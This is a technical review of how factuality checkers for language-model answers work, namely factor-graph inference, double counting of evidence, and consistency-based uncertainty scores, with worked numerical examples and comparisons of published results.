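No version links two claims directly, so claims can affect each other only through shared passages. In the first version, claims share no passages, and the posteriors are the same as if each claim were computed separately. Joint inference across claims therefore begins with the second version.

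An exact algorithm could compute the posteriors by removing the variables one by one. To remove a variable, it multiplies all the factors that include it and adds the results for true and false, leaving a new table over the variable's neighbours. For a claim with 20 linked passages, that table would have about a million rows. Marinescu and colleagues use an approximate method called weighted mini-buckets, which splits the factors into small groups before adding and uses weights to limit the resulting error. They limited tables to about six variables, or 64 rows. Inference took less than 0.05 seconds per response, and nearly all the computing time goes into labelling the pairs.

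### A worked example

In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Suppose the claim is that the fictional chemist Elena Varga won a state prize in 1958. The first passage could be an obituary that mentions the prize and the year, and the second could be a university history that lists 1957 as the year of her only state prize.

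Each passage sends the claim a message, which is a pair of weights: one for the claim being true and one for it being false. To compute each weight, the program adds up the two cases in which the passage itself is true or false:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Obituary | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.800 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 |
| University history | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.900 |
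| Product | 0.0864 | 0.1854 |

The claim's two priors are equal, so they cancel. Its posterior is 0.0864/(0.0864 + 0.1854), or 0.32, which matches the published figure. The obituary multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3.88, and the university history multiplies them by 0.12.

The example continues with a third passage that contradicts the second and is neutral towards the claim. This could be a newspaper report that no chemist won a state prize in 1957. Marinescu and colleagues report that the claim's posterior rises to 0.59, so the claim now passes. How far it rises depends on the probability of the contradiction between the two passages:

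| Contradiction between the passages | Posterior of the claim |
|---|---|
| no third passage | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.985 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

The published 0.59 therefore requires a probability of about 0.985. At 0.9, the strength of the other contradiction in the example, the claim still fails because the university history has a high prior of 0.99. A contradiction at 0.9 from an equally trusted passage lowers it only to 0.92. Even a certain contradiction lowers it only to about one half, because one of the two passages must be wrong and both are equally trusted.

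An overconfident relation model could easily assign a probability of 0.985, and the third passage would then rescue the claim.

### Claims with no evidence either way

A claim that no passage entails or contradicts keeps its prior of 0.5, and FactReasoner labels it undecided. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, argue for treating such claims separately. Two worlds can produce the same retrieved evidence and still differ on whether a claim is true. A strict rule that uses only this evidence must give the same verdict in both worlds. It therefore can't accept every true claim that lacks evidence and also reject every false one, even with better inference.

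The posteriors preserve this distinction, but factual precision does not, because it counts undecided claims as unsupported. With Llama 3.1 70B as the relation model, the second version left about nine claims per biography undecided and marked only two as contradicted. Most of the claims that lowered a biography's score therefore had no evidence against them. Li and Song suggest making the penalty for missing support depend on how complete the evidence is. A claim that someone won a prize would then be penalized more if their name were missing from a full list of winners than if a short obituary didn't mention the prize.

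### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a local newspaper repeats the obituary's sentence in different words, and the search returns both texts. The paraphrase is not an exact duplicate, so it can enter the graph as a second passage. If it also entails the claim with probability 0.8, it multiplies the odds by 3.88 again:

| Support for the 1958 claim | Posterior |
|---|---|
| Obituary | 0.32 |
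| Obituary and one paraphrase | 0.64 |
| Obituary and one paraphrase, with an equivalence link of 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Obituary and two paraphrases | 0.88 |

The claim now passes, although the paraphrase contains no new information about Varga.

As with duplicate claims, linking the copies doesn't solve this. An equivalence link raises the posterior slightly. It makes the passages true or false together, but each was already 99% likely to be true, and most of the uncertainty is in the entailment labels. If the relation model mislabeled the obituary's sentence, it probably mislabeled the paraphrase too. The graph treats these as independent errors with a joint probability of 0.2 × 0.2, and no factor between the passages changes that. Merging the passages before inference brings the posterior back to 0.32.

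According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), multiplying is correct only if the two reports are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. If the reports share data or have correlated errors, that dependence needs its own model.

Repeated content is common in retrieved text, and most of the links that Marinescu and colleagues found between passages were equivalences. Some of these passages may be independent confirmations, but others probably share an origin. F1 may not reveal the error of counting the same evidence twice, because most claims in the biographies were true and Wikipedia is usually right, so the extra count will usually push the posterior in the right direction. The error should do more damage when a false statement has spread widely.

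### How much a second report is worth

Two reports from a shared source are often more than copies. The local newspaper might have reused the obituary but also checked the prize list. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite a standard result for reports with normally distributed errors. If each pair of reports has correlation $\rho$, then $k$ reports are worth

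$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two reports are worth two if $\rho$ is 0 and one if $\rho$ is 1. With $\rho=0.5$ they are worth 1.33. Raising the obituary's odds of 3.88 to that power gives Varga's claim a posterior of about 0.42, between the 0.32 for a pure copy and the 0.64 for an independent report.

The formula is only approximate for statements that are true or false. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for reports that are each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At a correlation of 0.6, they were equivalent to 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

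A common remedy is to count each original source once. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to do this. Either a program removes all but one record per source before the language model receives the evidence, or the model receives all the records with an instruction to count each source once. Counting each source once is correct when its records are copies, but it discards information when they are partly independent.

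Shao and colleagues tested how an instruction to count each source once affects language models' accuracy. They gave the models six reports from two sources, along with the reliability of the reports and the dependence between them, and asked for the probability that a statement was true. Without further instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. When told to count each source once, they did so and became less accurate wherever the reports were not pure copies. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. It treated three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when dependence was strong but less accurate when it was weak.

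A real fact-checking system rarely knows how much its passages depend on one another. When Shao and colleagues gave the models a verbal description of the dependence instead of the numbers, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 with the numbers. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since the exact answer depends on the missing numbers. The strong models could do the arithmetic, so the harder problem is estimating the dependence.

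A model that has information about a source may not use it well. Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as showing that models can recognise cues about reliability and origin without acting on them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing confirms that the message came from that source.

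### Estimating reliability and detecting copies

FactReasoner allows a lower prior for a passage from a less reliable source but doesn't propose a way to estimate it. The choice of prior can decide whether a claim passes. If the university history had a prior of 0.7 instead of 0.99, it would multiply the odds of Varga's claim by 0.38 instead of 0.12, and the posterior would rise from 0.32 to 0.59. Lowering the prior would thus raise the posterior as much as adding the third passage did. The claim passes whenever the prior of the university history is below about 0.84.

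Shao and colleagues point to two older lines of research that estimate what FactReasoner assumes about its sources. Truth discovery estimates how reliable each source is, and related work on data integration infers which sources depend on each other. A typical truth-discovery program first weights all sources equally and selects the most common answer to each question. It then gives more weight to sources whose answers were often selected, selects answers again using the new weights, and repeats until little changes.

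Copying can defeat this procedure, because sites that copy each other will outvote the rest and then appear reliable. Shared mistakes help identify copying. Suppose two independent sites are each wrong on 10% of questions, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. They will both give the right answer 81% of the time, but the same wrong answer only 0.1% of the time. A few identical mistakes are therefore strong evidence of copying, much stronger than identical correct answers.

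Both methods need many questions that the same sources have answered. One biography with a few dozen passages from different websites provides too little data, so a fact-checking system would have to collect the sources' answers over many responses. It could then use the estimated reliabilities as priors and merge passages from sites that copy each other.

A fixed prior of 0.99 also makes manipulation easy. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that planted evidence can manipulate fact-verification systems. In FactReasoner, if two planted pages each entail a false claim with probability 0.9 and one genuine page contradicts it with probability 0.9, the claim gets a posterior of 0.89. If the planted pages had priors of 0.7, the posterior would be 0.46 and the claim would not count as supported.

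### When one passage supports many claims

Pooling also makes a passage look less likely with each extra claim it entails, even if nothing contradicts any of the claims. Mitchell and colleagues had to correct this problem in ConCoRD, their graph of a model's answers.

In the next table, a single passage entails several claims with probability 0.9, and the graph contains no other evidence:

| Claims entailed | Probability of the passage | Posterior of each claim |
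|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

An encyclopedia article that confirms ten statements in a biography should not lose credibility for doing so. The claims' probabilities all remain above one half, but a weak contradiction from another passage could now push any of them below it.

The effect disappears if the two rows in which the passage is false have weight 0.5 instead of $p$, so that the weights for a false passage add up to 1, as they do for a true one. Each claim's posterior then stays at 0.90 however many claims the passage entails. In the example with Varga's prize, the posterior falls only from 0.32 to 0.31.

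### Results on biographies

Marinescu and colleagues used the 157 labelled ChatGPT biographies to compare FactReasoner with three prompts that judge one claim at a time: the *FACTSCORE* prompt, the *VERISCORE* prompt and FactVerify. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B. Precision error is the average difference between a biography's estimated factual precision and the value from the human labels.

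| Method | Passages for each claim | F1, Wikipedia | F1, Google | Precision error, Wikipedia | Precision error, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | its own | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| FactVerify prompt | its own | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VeriScore prompt | its own | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| FactReasoner, first version | its own | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, second version | all | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
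| FactReasoner, third version | all, with links between them | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With Wikipedia passages, the second and third versions had a clear lead, and the difference in F1 from the FActScore prompt was statistically significant. The pattern was the same with two other language models. With Mixtral 8x22B, F1 rose from 0.72 for the first version to 0.83 for the second, compared with 0.74 for the FActScore prompt. With the small Granite 3.0 8B, it rose from 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the FActScore prompt.

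But the gain appears only with pooled passages, which the prompts did not include. Given the same evidence, the first version does slightly worse than the FActScore prompt. The experiment therefore shows that pooling helps, but not that a factor graph uses the pooled passages better than a prompt would.

Marinescu and colleagues argue that prompted methods would have to put all the retrieved text in the model's context window. With three passages per claim and at most 4,000 characters per passage, a biography with 31 claims has up to 372,000 characters of evidence, or roughly 90,000 tokens. This would fit in Llama 3.1's 128,000-token window, though long prompts tend to reduce accuracy. A more practical baseline would search the pool for the three passages most relevant to each claim and include only those in the prompt. Another would score each claim without joint inference, using FactReasoner's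 own labels for each pair of claim and passage and subtracting the strongest contradiction from the strongest entailment.

This second baseline might come close to the second version, which has no links between claims or between passages and so does little joint reasoning. As long as the passages stay near their prior of 0.99, each claim's posterior is nearly the result of multiplying the odds from that claim's own links. The third version lets passages weaken each other, but this left F1 unchanged.

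The Google results also suggest that access to evidence explains most of the gain. With five search results per claim, the first version rose from 0.71 to 0.81 and the FActScore prompt from 0.73 to 0.82, so pooling added little. Pooling also made the estimates of factual precision worse, because the second version accepted too many claims. Among all the methods with Google passages, the first version had the lowest precision error, and the second and third had the highest.

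### Two weaker tests

Marinescu and colleagues tested how the methods handle conflicting evidence on 1,000 true claims, each paired with one supporting and one contradicting passage. With Llama 3.1 70B, the first two versions of FactReasoner, which are identical in this test, accepted 88% of the claims. The third accepted 83%, and the prompts accepted between 6% and 35%. With Granite, the FactVerify prompt did slightly better than FactReasoner, accepting 63% of the claims compared with 61% to 62%.

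All 1,000 claims are true, so a program that accepts everything would score 100%. The test doesn't measure whether FactReasoner also accepts false claims when the evidence conflicts. The uncertain answers from the prompts may also have been right, since nothing in the setup marks either passage as more reliable.

When one passage in the graph supports a claim, another contradicts it, and the priors are equal, the claim passes exactly when the entailment has a higher probability than the contradiction. A contradiction link between the two passages doesn't change the result, because it weakens both equally. The differences between the second and third versions probably come from passage pairs that the relation model mislabelled.

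The other tests used answers without human labels. In one, Llama 3.3 70B answered 200 questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians, with about 22 claims per answer. The table shows the share of claims each method accepted, again with Llama 3.1 70B as the checker. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model with its own prompt, served as a reference.

| Method | Wikipedia | Google |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 0.69 | 0.82 |
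| FactReasoner, first version | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| FactReasoner, second version | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| FactReasoner, third version | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

A higher share is not necessarily better, because nobody knows how many of the claims are true. The FActScore prompt accepted the most claims. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that many of these were errors, as on the biographies, but acknowledge that they can't check this without labels. In an earlier version of the paper, they say FactReasoner accepted more claims than DeepSeek-V3 because of false entailments. The share for FactReasoner's second version rose from 0.45 to 0.76 when only the source of the passages changed, so it depends heavily on how much of the subject the source covers. For the unlabelled datasets, Marinescu and colleagues conclude only that FactReasoner performed comparably to the other methods.

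### An entropy score that rewards certain falsehood

FactReasoner also computes a score for the whole response from the posteriors of its $n$ claims:

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-P(a_i)\log_{10}P(a_i)$$

Here $P(a_i)$ is the posterior probability of claim $i$. Marinescu and colleagues interpret a score closer to 0 as a more truthful response. They write that $E$ is 0 if every claim is certainly true, 0.15 if every claim is undecided, and infinite if every claim is certainly false.

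The last value is wrong. As $P$ approaches 0, $-\log P$ grows without limit, but $P$ shrinks faster and the product approaches 0:

| Posterior of every claim | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 0 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The score therefore doesn't separate claims that are certainly true from claims that are certainly false. A response whose claims all have a posterior of 0.001 scores slightly better than one whose claims all have a posterior of 0.99. The score is worst when the claims have a posterior of about 0.37.

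The published results show that, in practice, the score mostly measures how many claims are undecided. On the AskHistorians answers with Google passages, the second version of FactReasoner scored 0.04 with both Granite and Llama, although Granite marked seven claims per answer as contradicted and Llama only one. On the biographies, a small relation model that marked 16 claims as contradicted and four as undecided scored 0.09, which was better than the 0.10 for a graph built with Llama that had one contradicted claim and 16 undecided ones.

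Removing the factor $P(a_i)$ in front of the logarithm would make the score grow without limit as claims become certain to be false. The average posterior is even simpler, and it directly estimates the share of true claims if the posteriors are calibrated.

### Are the posteriors calibrated?

IBM describes the outputs of its FactReasoner software as calibrated probability estimates. Marinescu and colleagues support this with a Brier score of 0.18 on the biographies, using the second version with Llama and Wikipedia passages. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's probability and its label, which is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it is unsupported.

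The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate supported claims from unsupported ones. About 62% of the claims in the biographies were supported, so giving every claim a probability of 0.62 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a Brier score of about 0.24. The score of 0.18 therefore shows that the posteriors contain useful information, but not whether they are calibrated.

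The entropy score $E$ can help answer this question because it limits the Brier score expected of calibrated probabilities. If probabilities are calibrated, their expected Brier score is the average of $P(1-P)$. For each claim, $P(1-P)$ is at most $-P\ln P$, which is 2.3 times the claim's contribution to $E$. The second version had an $E$ of 0.06 on the same biographies, so calibrated posteriors would have an expected Brier score of at most 0.15, allowing for rounding. The actual score was 0.18, so the posteriors were too extreme on average. Double counting would produce this overconfidence, and so would a relation model with label probabilities too close to 1.

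The same score of 0.06 suggests that the loss of credibility in passages that entail many claims was limited in this test. The nine undecided claims account for about 0.045 of the score, so most of the remaining claims must have had posteriors far from one half. Either few passages entailed many claims, or the software treats such passages differently from the published tables.

### Learning the factors from data

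FactReasoner gets its factors from a relation model used without task-specific training. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Alege (2026) instead trains a network to produce them. The method, Latent Posterior Factors, uses several pieces of evidence to answer questions such as whether a company complies with tax rules.

A variational autoencoder first turns each piece of evidence into a probability distribution over vectors, whose spread represents how uncertain the evidence is. The program draws sample vectors from this distribution, converts each into probabilities for the possible answers, and averages these probabilities. The average becomes the factor for that piece of evidence, which the program weakens if the evidence is uncertain. A sum-product network, a structure of additions and multiplications that allows fast exact inference, then multiplies the prior by all the factors.

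Training can correct factors that are too confident, which is one weakness of FactReasoner, but the method can still count the same evidence twice. Each factor's weight depends on how uncertain that piece of evidence is, not on how much it overlaps with the others, so a paraphrase of the same evidence still adds a second factor. A second version of the method replaces the multiplication with a trained network that also compares pieces of evidence with each other. This network could learn to discount copies, but only if its training data included copies with the correct answers.

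Alege reports accuracy of up to 97.8% and a calibration error of 1.4%. Seven of the eight subjects tested use synthetic data, and the eighth uses FEVER, a standard collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In synthetic data, the program that generates the evidence also determines how it relates to the answer, and a network trained on such data can learn that relation. Real passages may not follow it when their writers copy, misquote or ignore each other.

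The comparison systems include a BERT classifier, a graph neural network called R-GCN, prompted large language models, and evidential deep learning, which trains a network to estimate its own uncertainty. None of them is a close competitor. R-GCN was designed for knowledge graphs with many entities and types of relation, not for a handful of passages about one question. The prompted models are at a disadvantage on the synthetic subjects because they weren't trained on the generated data. The named baselines don't include FactReasoner or a simple product of a relation model's probabilities. Comparison with that product would show whether the learned factors are better than ready-made ones.

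Training also includes a search over random seeds, the starting values that make one run differ from another. Alege reports averages over 15 seeds as well as results for the best one. Only the averages can be compared fairly with other systems, unless those systems had the same search. The most informative comparison is between Alege's two versions, because they share an encoder and differ mainly in how they combine the evidence. Of the eight tests, FEVER is the closest to checking claims in a language model's answers, but its claims are short, separate statements, so it can't show whether a shared graph helps to judge several claims from one response.

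## Scoring claims by agreement across repeated answers

A program can check a response without retrieved evidence by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same prompt. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples several full texts and measures how well they agree with each part of the original response. Earlier researchers had sampled several chains of reasoning and kept the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT needs no database or access to the model's internal probabilities. The paper tests five measures of agreement: shared word sequences, similarity between word vectors, answers to questions about the text, a natural language inference model, and a prompt to a language model. On annotated articles written by GPT-3, SelfCheckGPT could outperform methods that used the model's probabilities.

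Later methods score claims instead of sentences. Sawczyn and colleagues match triples across answers and also test a version that checks each fact directly against the answers' text. The most common score is self-consistency, the share of answers that entail a claim.

Self-consistency based on entailment treats an answer that omits a claim the same as one that contradicts it, so a true claim can score poorly because other answers leave it out. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues tested two alternatives in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. One counts only contradictions, and the other divides the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities. The entailment probability alone had a higher AUROC than both in all ten combinations of five models and two datasets. Omissions therefore help to identify unsupported claims,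 probably because a model tends to repeat the facts it has learned well.

Counting also limits the scores of some conflicting claims. If no answer contradicts itself, each answer gives at most one birth year, so the self-consistency scores of rival years add up to at most 1.

### From counting to a graph

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, by Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, treats these counts as part of a graph. Their method, Graph Uncertainty, has four steps:

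1. The model answers the same prompt five or ten times, once with its most likely words and otherwise with random sampling.
2. The model splits five of the answers into claims.
3. It merges the lists one after another, adding a claim only if no claim already on the list entails it.
4. It judges which answers entail which claims, and the program links each such pair.

In this graph, self-consistency is simply a claim's number of links divided by the number of answers.

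The result of the merging step can depend on the order of the lists. If "born in 1921" comes first, the program drops "born in the 1920s", but in the opposite order it keeps both.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether other measures of a claim's position in the graph work better than the number of links. The best was closeness, which is high when a claim is a short distance from everything else:

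$$C(v)=\frac{N-1}{\sum_{u}d(v,u)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, counting both answers and claims, and $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $v$ to $u$.

Suppose answer 1 contains claims a, b and c, answer 2 contains a and b, and answer 3 contains a and d. The graph has seven nodes:

| Claim | Self-consistency | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/3 | 9 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
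| b | 2/3 | 13 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| c | 1/3 | 15 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| d | 1/3 | 17 | 6/17 = 0.35 |

Claims c and d each have one link, so self-consistency gives them the same score. From c, answer 1 is one step away, a and b are two, answers 2 and 3 are three, and d is four, for a total of 15. From d, answer 3 is one step away, a is two, answers 1 and 2 are three, and b and c are four, for a total of 17. Claim c has the smaller total, and therefore the higher score, because answer 1 also contains b, which answer 2 repeats.

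If answer 3 contained only d, no path would connect d to the rest of the graph. Jiang and colleagues multiply closeness by the share of the other nodes that a claim can reach, so d would score only 0.17.

### What closeness rewards

In most graphs of this kind, closeness reduces to a simple sum. Suppose at least one claim appears in every answer, as a does here. No node is then more than four steps from any claim. With $m$ answers and $n$ claims, the sum of distances for a claim is

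$$3m+4(n-1)-2(k+q)$$

where $k$ is the claim's number of links and $q$ is the number of other claims that share at least one answer with it. Within one graph, closeness therefore ranks claims by $k+q$. Claim c has one link and two companions, and d has one link and one companion.

The other claims that appear alongside a claim may help indicate whether it is true. If a model has learned the facts about a person well, its answers should repeat a core of them, and an answer that contains most of this core is probably about the right person. In graphs of GPT-3.5 biographies, Jiang and colleagues found that false claims were generally farther from other claims than true claims were.

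But the formula counts all companions equally, regardless of how well supported they are. If answer 3 also contained a made-up claim e, then d would have two companions and the same closeness as c. Longer answers therefore raise the scores of all their claims. For example, a claim that appears in only one answer, with 25 other claims, has a $k+q$ of 26, while a claim that appears in two short answers with 14 other claims between them has twice the self-consistency but a $k+q$ of only 16.

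The graph also has no links for contradictions. Suppose c is the claim that the fictional chemist Elena Varga was born in 1921, d is the claim that she was born in 1920, and 1920 is correct. Claim c has the higher closeness score because answer 1 contains one more claim, which is unrelated to her birth.

Neither score can detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, the kind that Tan and colleagues studied. If every answer gives 1921, that claim has the highest possible self-consistency and closeness even when it is wrong.

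A repeated error can also lead to others. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. Its other answers contain similar biographies, so the invented claims support each other in the graph. But when the researchers asked only about the person's profession, the model gave inconsistent answers.

### Three comparisons with plain counting

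Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on biographies from FActScore and on paragraphs about subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about a wide range of entities. With GPT-4 and ten answers on FActScore, closeness had an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.839 for self-consistency. Closeness had a higher AUROC than self-consistency in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and number of answers, by 0.016 to 0.057. The gains in AUPRC for finding false claims were larger, from 0.04 to 0.15.

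Other graph measures generally did worse than plain counting. Betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a claim, never had a higher AUROC than self-consistency. It is zero for every claim with a single link, so it can't separate c from d. Eigenvector centrality, which depends on the importance of a node's neighbours, never had a higher AUROC than self-consistency either. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits a node, had a higher AUROC in two of the 12 combinations.

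Bouchard and colleagues tested five newer models in 2026, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten sampled answers for comparison. One dataset contained biographies, and the other covered chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They scored each claim by its average entailment probability across the sampled answers. In their detailed table, a graph measure had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.01. This comparison favours the graphs, because it takes the best of five graph measures in each combination. Average entailment had the best AUPRC in all ten.

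Fan and colleagues tested both scores, closeness and counting, as baselines on six models with five answers each. They used biographies and LongFact, a set of prompts on many subjects. Closeness had a higher AUROC than counting for four of the six models on biographies, but for only one on LongFact.

The table gives each study's average AUROC across models, using the ten-answer results from Jiang and colleagues:

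| Study | Texts | Counting or average entailment | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | FActScore biographies | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| | PopQA subjects | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | FActScore biographies | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Science and geography | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Fan and colleagues | FActScore biographies | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | LongFact | 0.72 | 0.71 |

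Closeness also takes more computation than average entailment. With ten sampled answers, Bouchard and colleagues count 31 extra language model calls per prompt for a graph and 11 for average entailment. The graph needs about 750 entailment comparisons instead of 250.

### Why the results differ

None of the studies isolates the cause of the disagreement, so the explanations here are inferences from their designs and results.

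Ties probably explain part of closeness's advantage over self-consistency. With five answers, self-consistency can take only five values for a claim that appears at least once, so many true and false claims get the same score. Closeness breaks many of these ties. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, its AUROC advantage was smaller with ten answers than with five for every model on both main datasets, as expected if some of the gain comes from breaking ties. Adding the model's stated confidence to self-consistency also breaks ties, and this recovered part of the gain in all six tests with five answers.

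Bouchard and colleagues average entailment probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no links, so few claims tie on their simple score and closeness has few ties to break. They leave out the number of links because they consider it equivalent to average entailment, but the two can differ. A claim with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 has as many links as one with 0.99 and 0.95, but a lower average. Including both scores would have shown how much the continuous probabilities help.

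Ties can't be the whole explanation, though. Fan and colleagues counted yes-or-no links across only five answers, and closeness still did worse than counting for most models on LongFact.

The choice of claims may also matter. Jiang and colleagues scored claims merged from five answers, whereas Bouchard and colleagues scored only the claims in the original response. A merged list probably contains more claims that appear in only one answer, and closeness centrality has the most ties to break among those claims.

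The two teams also scale closeness differently. Bouchard and colleagues divide the smallest possible sum of distances by the actual sum, so a claim found in every answer always scores 1. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, such a claim in a graph with ten answers scores 0.57 if there are 30 merged claims and 0.53 if there are 90. Both formulas rank the claims within a graph in the same order, but Jiang and colleagues' formula gives lower scores for subjects on which the answers vary more. A model probably knows less about those subjects, so the lower scores may contain useful information that Bouchard and colleagues' formula removes.

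In both 2026 studies, closeness did better on biographies than on other subjects. If the model confuses two people, the whole biography can be wrong, so the surrounding claims help show whether a given claim is accurate. An answer about a chemical element might discuss its isotopes or its industrial uses, and an unusual choice of topic is little evidence about accuracy. The near-tie on Natural Questions fits this explanation, but the clear gains on PopQA, which covers many kinds of subject, do not.

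The AUPRC results are not comparable, because Jiang and colleagues report AUPRC for finding false claims, while the values in Bouchard and colleagues' tables are plausible only for finding true ones. For example, about 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims in biographies were true, and the tables list an AUPRC of 0.90 alongside an AUROC of 0.79. That AUPRC would be implausibly high for finding the false claims. Both sets of results could be correct if closeness is better at ranking the least supported claims and average entailment is better at ranking the most supported ones.

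For a new system, average entailment is the better starting point. With newer models it performs about as well as closeness, and it takes less computation and doesn't depend on the length of the other answers.

### Rankings, not probabilities

A closeness of 0.40 does not mean that a claim has a 40% chance of being true. In the small example, c and d give rival birth years, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. With the scaling that Bouchard and colleagues use, however, their scores are 0.60 and 0.53, which add up to 1.13.

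Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups claims by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of true claims.

| Score | Calibration error, biographies | Calibration error, science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Average entailment | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Closeness | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| PageRank | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
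| Betweenness | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

PageRank's large calibration error comes mainly from the scale of its scores. They add up to 1 over all the nodes, so in a graph with 80 nodes the average score is about 0.01. Because the scores are so close to 0, the calibration error is almost equal to the share of true claims. For GPT-4o's biographies, that share was 0.79 and the error was 0.78. PageRank still ranked those claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.69, so rescaling its scores using labelled claims could remove most of the error.

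Average entailment and closeness are much better calibrated, but their values are still not very useful as probabilities. On science and geography, average entailment had Brier scores of 0.22 to 0.24. Assigning every claim the same probability, equal to the overall share of true claims, would have scored between 0.19 and 0.22.

A cutoff chosen for one score may not work for another. For Llama 4's biographies, average entailment reached an F1 of 0.840 with its own cutoff and 0.757 with the cutoff chosen for closeness. Cutoffs transferred better between datasets, where F1 for claims fell by at most 0.028. But this is weak evidence that the cutoffs are useful, since accepting every claim in Llama 4's biographies would give an F1 of about 0.81.

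Using a PageRank score of 0.01 as a prior in a factor graph would mark a claim as almost certainly false, even if every answer contains it. A program would first need to learn from labelled claims how each score relates to the probability that a claim is true.

In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative to centrality. They arrange the same graph into nested clusters and score each claim by adding up an entropy value along the path from the whole graph to that claim. They describe the score as a relative measure of uncertainty, not an exact probability of correctness. They write that well-connected claims get low uncertainty, but the printed formula can give them high uncertainty instead. With only one level of clustering, it gives 0.48 to claim a, which every answer contains, and 0.27 to claim c.

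### Logical links between short answers

Graph Uncertainty records only whether an answer entails a claim. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) groups it with other methods that compute scores from the structure of a graph. Some of those methods also use the direction of entailment between answers. Semantic entropy doesn't, so it treats "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as different answers, although the first entails the second.

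*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) uses both entailment and contradiction between sampled answers. Its method, Logical Graph Uncertainty, groups answers with the same meaning, then draws an arrow from each group to the more general groups it entails. A group that no other group entails is a root. Each root receives its own share of the samples plus the shares of all the groups it entails. The method rescales these totals to add up to 1, computes their entropy, and multiplies the result by 1 plus the fraction of root pairs that contradict each other.

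Suppose a model answers the same question ten times in each of two cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers | 1926 | 1926 |
| Three answers | the 1920s | 1929 |
| Three answers | the early 20th century | the 1920s |
| Semantic entropy | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Logical Graph Uncertainty | 0 | 1.38 |

In the first case, 1926 entails the other two answers, so there is one root and no uncertainty. In the second, 1926 and 1929 are both roots. Each also receives the share for "the 1920s", which gives totals of 0.7 and 0.6. After rescaling, the entropy is 0.69, and the contradiction doubles it.

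Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions. With Falcon 7B Instruct, the method's AUROC was 0.025 to 0.071 higher than that of semantic entropy. It was only 0.002 to 0.020 higher than that of kernel language entropy, which uses graded similarity between answers, and the confidence intervals were about ±0.05. The method had the best value in roughly half of all combinations of model, dataset and measure, and the best average rank across them. Its advantage over semantic entropy tended to be larger where more questions had answers that entailed one another.

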